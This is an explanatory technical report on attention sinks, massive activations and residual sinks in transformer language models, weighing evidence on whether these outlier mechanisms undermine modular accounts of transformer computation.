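# Whether global outlier mechanisms undermine modular accounts of transformer computation

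## What attention sinks, massive activations and modules are

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). During training, most transformers develop a small number of extreme internal values. Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a very large share of the network's attention although they carry little meaning. Massive activations are numbers in the network's running state that grow to thousands of times the usual size. In most models, designers did not add either one deliberately, but both recur across model families, and many parts of the network respond to them at once.

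Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, usually breaks a network into components and works out what each one does. This assumes that the network is modular in some useful sense. That assumption may be wrong if a few outlier values control all the components together. But these values might instead allow components to work independently, or they might be side effects of engineering with little bearing on modularity.

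### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand entries. Each position in the list is a dimension. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, and each block adds something to them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for the widely used Llama family of models as

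$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)),$$

where $H_i$ holds one row per token and $F_i$ is the block. The running vector for each token is the residual stream. Blocks never overwrite it. They only add, so whatever an early block puts there stays until a later block adds its negative.

Blocks of two kinds alternate. An attention block moves information between tokens, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token $t$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $t$, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

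$$A_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{l \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\, v_j.$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights sum to one, so a head must attend to some token even when there is nothing useful to fetch. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every token can attend to.

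The other kind, the feed-forward block, handles each token separately. In Llama-type models it computes

$$F(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}x)\big),$$

where the $W$s are learned matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones towards zero. Since the block multiplies two functions of its input together, it can turn an ordinary input into a very large output, which is how a few early blocks produce massive activations.

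Before a block reads the residual stream, RMSNorm brings each token's vector to a standard size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

with $d$ the number of dimensions and $\lVert h \rVert$ the length of the vector. (Models also multiply each dimension by a learned weight, which the formula leaves out.) Take the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), which RMSNorm leaves as it is. Raise the last entry to 100 and the result is roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2). Three entries have shrunk fiftyfold although no block touched them. Softmax has the same character, since one large score takes weight away from all the others. Both are normalizations, meaning steps that rescale a set of numbers jointly, and they are the main route by which a single extreme value can reach everything around it.

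### Three kinds of outlier

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines an attention sink as a position that attracts disproportionate attention across many queries, whatever the mechanism. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also requires the token to carry little information. The looser definition is safer here because the stricter one assumes that a sink contributes nothing, which is part of what is in dispute.

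Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the marker that opens the sequence on a typical prompt. They also counted sink heads, using a measure from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). Under this measure, a head counts as a sink if its average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, which Barbero and colleagues set at 0.3. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also found that the first token's residual-stream vector is enormous, but its keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. The key attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Because the value is short, a head attending to the first token outputs very little. The shrinking of the sink's value is called value drain.

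*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) roughly defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Of some 40,000 values in the state examined for a short sentence, at most four met the definition. All were in two fixed dimensions, 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or line break.

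A residual sink is a fixed dimension that stays unusually large on nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) coined the term in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. Their clearest example is Qwen3-Next, where dimension 1572 is larger than all others on token after token, yet the largest value anywhere in the model's residual stream is 38.5, well below a massive activation.

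The residual stream at one layer is a grid with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. A massive activation is a single cell in this grid, and a residual sink is a whole column. An attention sink appears instead in a head's table of attention weights, as one token to which nearly every other token gives most of its weight. RMSNorm rescales each row separately, so a massive activation on the first token rescales only that token's vector and influences the rest of the text only when heads attend to that token. A residual sink directly affects the rescaling of almost every token.

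The categories can overlap. Qiu and colleagues report that in Qwen3-235B, dimension 1423 has a massive activation on the first token, where it exceeds 1,000, and remains large on most other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, by contrast, Sun, Chen and colleagues used an older, looser criterion to find 10 and 25 dimensions that were large across many tokens, and none of them contained a massive activation. The outliers also separate in GPT-OSS, which has a learnable sink built into its attention formula. Qiu and colleagues found that the attention sinks on real tokens and the massive activations both disappear in this model, while the residual sinks persist. A result about one kind of outlier therefore can't be assumed to hold for the others without further testing.

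### What "modular" can mean

Disputes about modularity go wrong easily because the word covers at least three claims. They can be called additivity, separability and conditional use.

Additivity is the claim that components contribute separately to a common sum. Its standard statement is Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Transformer code usually stacks the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut this matrix into a slice for each head, and that the result is then a plain sum,

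$$W_O\,[r^{1}; r^{2}; \dots] = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h},$$

where $r^h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_O^h$ its slice. On this basis they described heads as independent and additive. Each reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, and two heads that write to different directions need not interact at all. For the small models in their paper, they could expand the whole network into a sum of paths from input to output and study each path by itself.

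Those models had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. The paper also set layer normalization aside because one can merge it into neighboring weights "up to a variable scaling". That was a reasonable simplification for a first attempt, but outliers act through that variable scaling. They cannot make the sum false, since it is an identity of arithmetic, but they threaten the further idea that one can read off what each term contributes without knowing the others. If a large value written by one block sets the scale at which every later block reads, the terms depend on each other even though they still add up.

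In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) estimated how far each attention head in GPT-2 Small directly pushed the model towards the correct next token. GPT-2 Small uses LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm. The usual shortcut for this estimate holds the final normalization factor fixed, while the exact calculation subtracts the head's output and normalizes again. The shortcut's error averaged 49% of the true effect. After they removed the normalization layers through further training, the error was zero, as it had to be, because a model without that division is linear at its last step. The 49% is the error from normalization as a whole, and the experiment did not isolate the share due to outliers.

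Interactions between attention heads are another obstacle to additivity, besides normalization. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of experiments that alter or switch off heads, concludes that heads suppress one another and make negative contributions, so they interact in ways that go beyond adding up features.

Separability is the claim that one can remove a function without harming others. The strictest test is the double dissociation from neuroscience, in which damage in one place impairs function A and spares B, while damage in another place impairs B and spares A. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applies this test at three levels. Two functions may occupy different neurons, share neurons but separate after a rotation of the space so that each has its own set of perpendicular directions,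 or separate only along directions that are not perpendicular. A network can fail at the neuron level, which is the strictest, and pass at one of the others. Some networks do well even at the neuron level. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found that, in six language models, disabling the neurons most important to a task cut accuracy by 25.9% on tasks from the same cognitive domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains.

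A shared outlier would threaten the separability of two functions if damaging one of them disturbed the outlier. Suppose the neurons that produce a massive activation also handled part of grammar. Removing that part of grammar would then disrupt every component that relies on the outlier, so arithmetic would suffer along with syntax. But if the outlier is a constant that neither function alters, damaging one function can still leave the other intact. Two machines on the same power line both stop when the power fails, but either can be unplugged without stopping the other. Likewise, if removing the outlier impairs both functions, that isn't evidence that they are one module.

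Conditional use is the claim that components do their work only on the inputs that need it. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe. In that case it attends sharply to the apostrophe, which has the largest value vector. Otherwise it attends to the start-of-sequence marker, which has the smallest value vector, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Leaving the stream almost unchanged is called a no-op. A head is dormant on inputs where it performs a no-op and active on inputs where it writes something substantial.

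An outlier would undermine conditional use if it switched many heads on and off together, or if the same few heads were active whatever the input. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a tendency toward the second pattern, which they call head collapse, where a fixed minority of heads performs most of a layer's computation. If each head independently computes how much attention to give the sink for each token, conditional use survives and may even depend on the outlier.

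So a single mechanism can damage one kind of modularity and support another. A massive activation on the first token dominates that token's vector after RMSNorm, so every later head that attends there reads nearly the same thing. A full account of such a head must include a value that another block wrote many layers earlier, which counts against any strong form of additivity. But the same constant gives each head a dependable place to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere, which supports conditional use. The effect on separability could go either way. Conversely, in Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 without normalization, each head's direct effect on the output is exactly additive, but syntax and arithmetic could still share heads.

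### Global and distributed

A mechanism is global when many components depend on one cause, and distributed when many causes together produce a result that no single one accounts for. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B are clearly global, but they are hardly distributed at all because they consist of at most four numbers.

Saha and colleagues show that computations can be both distributed and modular, though people often treat the two as opposites. If two computations use separate sets of neurons and one rotates the whole activation space, every neuron then takes part in both computations. Each computation still has its own directions, so one can remove either without affecting the other. The usual evidence that neurons serve several purposes at once therefore doesn't settle whether outliers undermine modularity. A global mechanism raises a different worry, that all the modules, however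 one defines them, depend on the same thing.

Attention sinks are global in some respects and local in others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as operating globally, since they create nearly constant vectors that persist across layers and act like extra model parameters. They describe sinks as operating locally, by modulating the output of individual heads. Both descriptions can apply to the same token. The first token is a single cause that affects most heads, but the amount of attention it receives varies from head to head.

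Some sinks also pass on content. In vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words, Fesser and colleagues found two types of sink that produce similar attention patterns. No-op sinks have values less than a fifth of the ordinary size. Broadcast sinks have values of ordinary size, and a head that attends to one adds nearly the same vector to every token. A broadcast sink is global in a stronger sense than a no-op sink because the components share content as well as a place to direct their attention. These results come only from vision models, so they don't show how common broadcast sinks are in language models.

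### Three positions

One view is that trained transformers rely on shared, network-wide biases and gates, so describing them in terms of separable modules is inaccurate. A rival view is that outliers let components do nothing, which allows each component to act only when it is relevant to the input. A third view is that outliers are by-products of design choices, such as where to put normalization, and reveal little about how a transformer must organize its computation.

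Most of the papers behind these positions are about outliers and take no side on modularity. Su and colleagues sort the literature into work that exploits attention sinks, work that explains them and work that tries to remove them. Much of the motive is practical, because extreme values make it hard to store a model's numbers at low precision, and sinks affect how much memory a long text requires. Sun, Chen and colleagues call massive activations indispensable biases, and Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers help to keep training stable. Neither paper concludes that transformers lack modules, so that conclusion requires a further inference. The by-product position requires a similar one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that they could suppress sinks or massive activations separately without making the model worse at predicting text. This finding concerns what a transformer needs, and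 does not yet show how its parts relate.

Fu and colleagues come closest to making an explicit claim about modularity, and their claim favors modules. They compare an attention layer to a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks. The heads are the independent experts, and the sink supplies the routing. This argument concerns whether the model uses different heads for different inputs. They base the claim that heads are independent on the architecture, much as Elhage and colleagues did, and the routing analogy does not by itself show that one could remove a head's function and leave the others intact.

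## The case for global dependence: one early layer supplies a constant to the whole network

The best evidence for network-wide dependence comes from tracing massive activations to their source. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, one or two early feed-forward blocks write a few huge numbers into the first token's vector. The numbers stay there through most of the network's layers, and every attention head in those layers uses them to compute its key and value for that token. On this account, these few early values act like a parameter that the whole model shares.

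### How the value appears, persists and disappears

The first token can attend only to itself, so each head gives it an attention weight of exactly one. Queries and keys then make no difference, and the output of the attention block reduces to

$$F_{\mathrm{attn}}(x) = \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\, x = W_{VO}\, x,$$

where $x$ is the token's vector after RMSNorm and $W_V^h$ is the matrix that computes head $h$'s values. This is a fixed linear map, the same for every prompt. In a trained model it turns the first token's vector towards one particular direction, to which an early feed-forward block responds far more strongly than to any other.

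Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, and 99.65% developed massive activations in Llama 2 7B and 98.40% in Qwen2.5 7B. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose starting vectors had barely changed during training. Tokens that developed massive activations in first position rarely did so later. Periods and line breaks can also develop them because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, whatever precedes them, so nearly the same fixed map acts on them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call all tokens with massive activations spike tokens.

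The amplification comes from the multiplication inside the feed-forward block. For spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU returns roughly what it receives, so both factors are linear functions of the input. Each output dimension $k$ then becomes a quadratic form $x^\top S_k x$, with $S_k$ a symmetric matrix made from the block's weights. An eigenvector of such a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. In the dimensions that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ dwarfs the rest, which leaves the rank-one formula

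$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s_\star \cdot x)^2.$$

Here $s_\star$ is the unit eigenvector, which gives the trigger direction. All the affected dimensions have nearly the same $s_\star$, so a token triggers them together and the ratios between their outputs stay almost fixed. RMSNorm sets the length of $x$ to $\sqrt{d}$, so the formula equals $\lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s_\star$. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output averages about $\lambda_k$. A perfectly aligned vector produces $d$ times as much, or 4,096 times in Llama 2 7B.

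This derivation does not apply to every model. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked six models and found that SiLU passes its input roughly unchanged only in LLaMA-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.23, where 1 would mean the same direction. They derived the quadratic growth differently. If one dimension of the input grows to a large value $z$, both factors in the formula grow in proportion to $z$, so the block's output approaches $z^2$ times a fixed vector. The quadratic growth and the fixed pattern therefore hold more widely than the eigenvector argument does.

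The multiplication isn't essential either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block, and others with only attention blocks. Massive activations still formed, but they built up over several layers and reached only 688 and 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design.

In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks writes the massive activation into the residual stream, where it persists until the 62nd block writes nearly its negative, returning the vector to an ordinary size. Other models can spread the cancellation over several blocks, as Qwen2.5 14B does over four late ones. The blocks between the initial write and the cancellation typically contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to the affected dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, 29 of the 32 attention blocks, containing 928 heads, operate while the value is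 present. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports this account of persistence with its finding that, without residual connections, massive activations still emerged in early layers but largely stopped propagating.

### Why every head reads nearly the same vector

RMSNorm makes the vectors of different spike tokens almost identical. Take two tokens in a model with four dimensions:

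$$(1000,\,-800,\,1,\,3) \quad\text{and}\quad (1000,\,-800,\,-2,\,0.5).$$

The first two entries are massive activations, and the last two hold whatever distinguishes the tokens. Both vectors have a length of about 1,280.6. Since $\sqrt{4} = 2$, RMSNorm multiplies each by $2/1280.6$, or about 0.00156, and the results are

$$(1.562,\,-1.249,\,0.0016,\,0.0047) \quad\text{and}\quad (1.562,\,-1.249,\,-0.0031,\,0.0008).$$

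The third entries now differ by less than 0.005. Without the two large entries, RMSNorm would have made them 0.63 and −1.94. In this simple form, normalization changes only the vectors' length, not their direction. The massive activations have already aligned the vectors, and normalization shrinks the remaining differences. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that spike tokens in Llama 2 7B had varied directions before the early feed-forward block and cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

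Normalization also removes much of the variation in the massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the two largest in LLaMA2-7B over 100 sequences and found means of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0, each 5.5% of the mean's magnitude. If the two activations grow and shrink together, as their nearly fixed ratio implies, dividing by the vector's length removes most of the change.

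A head computes its key by multiplying the normalized vector by its own matrix $W_K^h$. In the example, both tokens get a key of about $1.56\,a_1 - 1.25\,a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the first two columns of that matrix. The key is therefore fixed within each head but differs between heads, because each has its own matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the space available to a head. In sink heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries are not consistently closer to the fixed key, and attention depends on content.

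If a model's input always begins with the same marker, the marker's vector at each layer is the same for every input, and no experiment is needed to show it. The marker attends only to itself, so its vector depends only on the marker and the model's weights. Constancy is more informative when the first token changes, so Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated start token. They gave it commonsense questions, mathematics, logic problems and open-ended text, ranging from about ten tokens to more than a thousand. The massive activation emerged at the same layer every time, and afterwards the first token's vector kept nearly the same direction across inputs and through the middle layers. They argue that the rigid key this vector produces makes attention less responsive to the input.

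### How few parts control the constant

Shi and colleagues found a single layer of emergence in each of ten models, such as layer 2 in Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. "Single" needs some qualification. When they removed that layer's feed-forward block, elevated values still appeared on the first token but faded in deeper layers. Other work found two stages of emergence in some models, including Pythia 410M. The exact layer is also uncertain for close relatives of Llama 3 8B. Shi and colleagues put it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, while Mao and colleagues found it in the second layer of a DeepSeek model derived from Llama. The two groups used different criteria, but both found an early origin.

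Mao and colleagues found that the second layer's feed-forward block produces the massive activation in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and traced it to dimension 894 of the block's input. This dimension averages about 8.8 on the first token. In one example, it lay between about −0.8 and 1 on the other tokens, and no other dimension of the first token reached 2. When they fed the block random vectors, moving the largest value to dimension 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to dimension 0 or 1742 did not. This is because a large value in dimension 894 makes the output almost a multiple of one column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, and that column has only a few large entries. They call dimension 894 the gating channel, and found a counterpart in each of the other five models.

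They also tested the effect on attention, using ten ordinary sentences. They overwrote only dimension 894, one of 2,048, on the first token and measured that token's share of attention across the heads in the next layer. The share fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 when they set the dimension to −7.5 or below, and the massive activations disappeared.

But the share stayed near 0.89 at values down to −2.5. That range includes zero and the values seen on ordinary tokens, so the sink does not need the unusual value of 8.8, and other dimensions must be able to trigger or sustain it. Even at −7.5, the first token still received almost half of the attention. The experiment shows that this dimension can suppress much of the sink, but not that it creates the sink alone.

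A single source does not account for every sink either. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some language models have additional sinks on several tokens, and that their properties differ fundamentally from those of the sink on the start marker.

Models with the same architecture tend to learn the same kind of constant, but where they store it depends on the training run. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds. No two versions shared any of their three largest dimensions on the sink token. Across the models studied, the layer of origin and the position of the sink also varied with the seed. The dimensions settled early within a run. In one version of Pythia-410M, the three dimensions that were largest at the end of training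 had been the largest since about step 4,000 of 143,000.

### Sinks as implicit attention biases

The idea that this constant acts as a parameter goes back to Sun, Chen and colleagues in 2024. They divided a head's output at token $t$ into the part from the set $C$ of tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \in C} A_{tj}\, v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} A_{tj}\, v_j.$$

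For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in LLaMA2-7B, $C$ contained the word "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly identical at every token and similar for other inputs. A quantity that a layer adds regardless of its input is a bias, so they concluded that the model had learned an implicit bias in attention.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" tests whether massive activations act as biases by training a small GPT-2 model with explicit ones. Each head has an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$, available at every position without belonging to any token. The paper compares this model with a standard one and with one that has an additional sink token at the start of its input. All three performed equally well, but massive activations disappeared only in the model with explicit biases, which suggests that supplying a bias is at least one of their uses.

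The word "bias" fits some heads better than others. The values $v_j$ in the first sum are nearly constant, but the weights $A_{tj}$ depend on the query at token $t$. If a head gives the sink 90% of its attention at one token and 20% at the next, the first sum shrinks but keeps its direction, and the weight left for other tokens rises from 10% to 80%. Such a head behaves more like a gate than a bias, because its output varies even though its reference point is constant.

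### Compression in the middle layers

Massive activations also affect how compressed a model's internal representations appear. In many language models, the tokens' vectors seem to occupy far fewer directions in the middle layers than at either end, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the pattern to the first token. They stacked the vectors of all the tokens into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of several perpendicular directions. Their measure of compression is the entropy

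$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

which is low when a few directions dominate. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

$\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. Even when $\alpha = 0$, the leading direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total, so a large enough first vector forces the entropy towards zero.

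The researchers found the pattern in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, although they tested the largest ones on a single prompt. Across six smaller models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the proportion of sink heads. In LLaMA3 8B, the researchers removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start marker and to no other token. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the proportion of sink heads, normally 0.85 to 1.0, was zero throughout the network.

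These results led to a theory called Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, heads spread their attention broadly and mix information between tokens. Massive activations then appear, sinks limit further mixing, and representations compress until about 85% of the way through the network. In the last layers, the lengths of the token vectors become similar again, and many heads attend sharply to particular positions, such as the previous token. If the theory is right, a few values on one token divide the whole network into these phases. The theory fits the finding that simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors did best at 25 to 75% of its depth, while next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layers.

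The word "compression" can mislead, however, because the matrix includes the first token's own vector, and the matrix's entropy can be low even when the ordinary tokens are not compressed at all. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 100 others, and all 101 are perpendicular, the entropy is about 0.002 bits. Without the first token, it is 6.6 bits, the maximum for 100 vectors. The theorem is correct, but the classifiers' success in the middle layers might have a cause other than compression.

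Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report exceptions. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors for all tokens and then shortens those of ordinary tokens, so no early layer has to enlarge the first token's vector. In some models, sinks persisted after an intervention removed the compression.

### From a shared constant to global dependence

An early block writes a few outlier activations, which normalization turns into a nearly constant vector. Hundreds of later heads compute a key and a value from that vector, and many of them give it most of their attention. Interfering with the activations' source can change attention throughout the network, and setting the activations to zero ruins the predictions of LLaMA2 models.

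The experiments support each of the earlier steps for particular models, but they do not establish the final step, that the heads are not separate modules. Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they regard the overlap with attention sinks as incidental because retraining with other normalizations can preserve the sinks alone.

The final step is doubtful because the shared vector is constant. If $c$ is the normalized vector of the first token, then head $h$ always computes the same key $W_K^h c$ and value $W_V^h c$. One could store both with the head and describe the head without mentioning the early block again. The GPT-2 model with explicit biases comes close to this arrangement, since each head had its own $k'$ and $v'$, and it performed as well as the standard model. Two heads that read the same constant share a dependency, but the constant carries no information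 from one to the other.

It is also uncertain whether the massive activations exist because the later heads use them. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that their main role is in training. A token that receives attention from many positions also accumulates the training signals, or gradients, that flow back from those positions. RMSNorm weakens a gradient roughly in proportion to the length of the token's vector, so a massive activation protects the first token from excessive gradients. When Chen and colleagues reduced these gradients, massive activations shrank but attention sinks remained. McClendon and colleagues add that a vector's size has little effect on the blocks that read it, because they receive it after normalization, but a large effect on the gradients. On this view, the later heads may merely use a constant that training produced for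 another reason.

A stronger case for global dependence would need a shared quantity that changes with the input, so that many components change together. The case would also be stronger if this quantity acted directly on every token, instead of only on heads that attend to the first token.

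## The case for global dependence: a few dimensions rescale all the others

Residual sinks, unlike massive activations, act directly on nearly every token. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues proposed that residual sinks serve to rescale all the other dimensions through RMSNorm, and that attention sinks similarly rescale a head's output through softmax. They call both effects outlier-driven rescaling.

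### How one dimension sets the scale

The three vectors below differ only in their first entry, but that entry changes the number by which RMSNorm divides all four.

| Vector in the residual stream | Length | What the next block receives |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | 10.15 | (1.97, 0.197, 0.197, 0.197) |
| (100, 1, 1, 1) | 100.01 | (2.00, 0.020, 0.020, 0.020) |

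The last three entries stay at 1 in the residual stream, but the next block receives them at full size, about a fifth, or a fiftieth, depending on the size of the first entry. The first entry barely changes between the second and third rows because it is already close to its ceiling of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 2 here. Once an outlier dominates the vector, its further growth therefore changes almost only the other dimensions of the block's input.

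The derivative of RMSNorm, which *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes out in matrix form, shows the same thing for small changes. For two different dimensions $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{x_i\,x_j}{S\,\lVert x\rVert^2}, \qquad S = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d},$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ the output. The effect on dimension $i$ is proportional to $x_j$. In (10, 1, 1, 1), a small increase in the first entry shrinks the second by ten times as much as the same increase in the third entry would. The effect is also proportional to $x_i$, so all the other dimensions shrink by the same percentage.

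*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) describes an early example of this mechanism in an image generator. Most of the generator's images contained blobs resembling water droplets. The generator normalized each of its internal feature maps separately, and the researchers hypothesized that a strong local spike dominated a map's statistics and so controlled the signal strength everywhere else in it. When they removed the normalization step, the droplets disappeared.

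### Why this couples more than an attention sink does

Each block receives the vector only after RMSNorm has divided it, so no block can avoid the divisor the way a head can avoid an attention sink by attending to other tokens. A residual sink therefore affects feed-forward blocks as directly as attention heads.

Residual sinks also persist without attention sinks. Qiu and colleagues found them in GPT-OSS and in a 24.6-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with gated attention. The gates suppressed the second model's massive activations, but dimension 304 was still larger than the rest on every token shown. A model without a shared reference token can therefore still have a shared scale.

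Much smaller models develop the same pattern. Vemula (2026) trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. In the standard version of the larger model, the average magnitude of the biggest dimension was 28.3 times the median. Vemula calls this a massive activation, but the dimension was about as large on the first token as on the others, so it is a residual sink as defined in this report. When Vemula normalized the queries and keys before comparing them, the ratio fell to 6.8 with almost no change in next-token prediction loss.

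One possible reason is that normalizing queries and keys cancels any common scale in the vectors they come from. An outlier can then no longer sharpen or flatten attention by rescaling those vectors, but it can still rescale the values and the inputs to feed-forward blocks. This would fit Qwen3-235B having a residual sink even though Qwen3 models normalize their queries and keys.

### Does the outlier carry content?

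The rescaling account implies that blocks use the outlier's effect on the other dimensions and make little use of the outlier itself. The main evidence comes from the learned weights $\lambda$ by which RMSNorm multiplies each dimension after the division. In the mixture-of-experts model, most of these weights were close to 1. The weight for dimension 304, the residual sink, differed from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004. A weight that low would reduce the normalized outlier in the vector (100, 1, 1, 1) from 2.00 to 0.008, less than half the value of the other dimensions (0.020). Qiu and colleagues compare this with value drain in attention sinks, because in both cases the model shrinks the outlier after it has affected the normalization.

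They also derive a bound on how large the output can be. Let $r$ be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the vector, and let the outlier's learned weight be at most $\epsilon$ times the largest weight, $\lambda_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{rms}(\text{output}) \le \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

For (10, 1, 1, 1), $r$ is 0.985. If $\epsilon$ is close to zero and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1, the root mean square of the output is at most 0.17. A network could therefore scale the whole input to a block up or down by changing one number.

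The weight of 0.004 is an extreme case, however, from a normalization before a feed-forward block. The most extreme weight before any attention block was 0.32, which in the same example would leave the outlier at 0.64, still 32 times as large as its neighbors. The outlier's content may therefore matter more to attention blocks than to feed-forward blocks.

A small normalization weight alone also doesn't show that a block uses little of the outlier. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* that a linear map directly follows this kind of normalization, so one can merge the weights into the map without changing what the model computes. A weight of 0.004 followed by a matrix column 250 times as large has the same effect as a weight of 1 followed by an ordinary column. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests that weight decay, a common training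 penalty on large parameters, keeps the weight and the column in balance, which makes such compensation less likely. But measuring how much of the outlier a block uses still requires the product of the two.

PreAffine, a modification that Qiu and colleagues introduced, gives more direct evidence. It multiplies the vector by a second set of learned weights before the division:

$$\mathrm{PreAffineRMSNorm}(x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda_1 \odot x).$$

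These weights are applied inside the normalization, so they change the divisor, and no later matrix can absorb them. If scaling requires a dominant dimension, the network can now produce one from an ordinary value by learning a large weight.

The trained models did this. In one model, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, while the loss improved by 0.003. In the mixture-of-experts model, it fell from 1,960 to 988, and the persistent outlier dimension disappeared from the residual stream. In a PreAffine model, $\lambda_1$ reached 7.19 in dimension 1326, where the ordinary weight $\lambda$ was only 0.06. Compared with setting both weights to 1, this makes the dimension's square count about 52 times as much towards the divisor, but the block receives the dimension at only 0.43 times the strength. This pairing is hard to explain except as a way of setting scale.

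The timing also fits this explanation. Outliers in the PreAffine model surged during the first tenth of training and then quickly diminished, perhaps because $\lambda_1$ needed time to grow.

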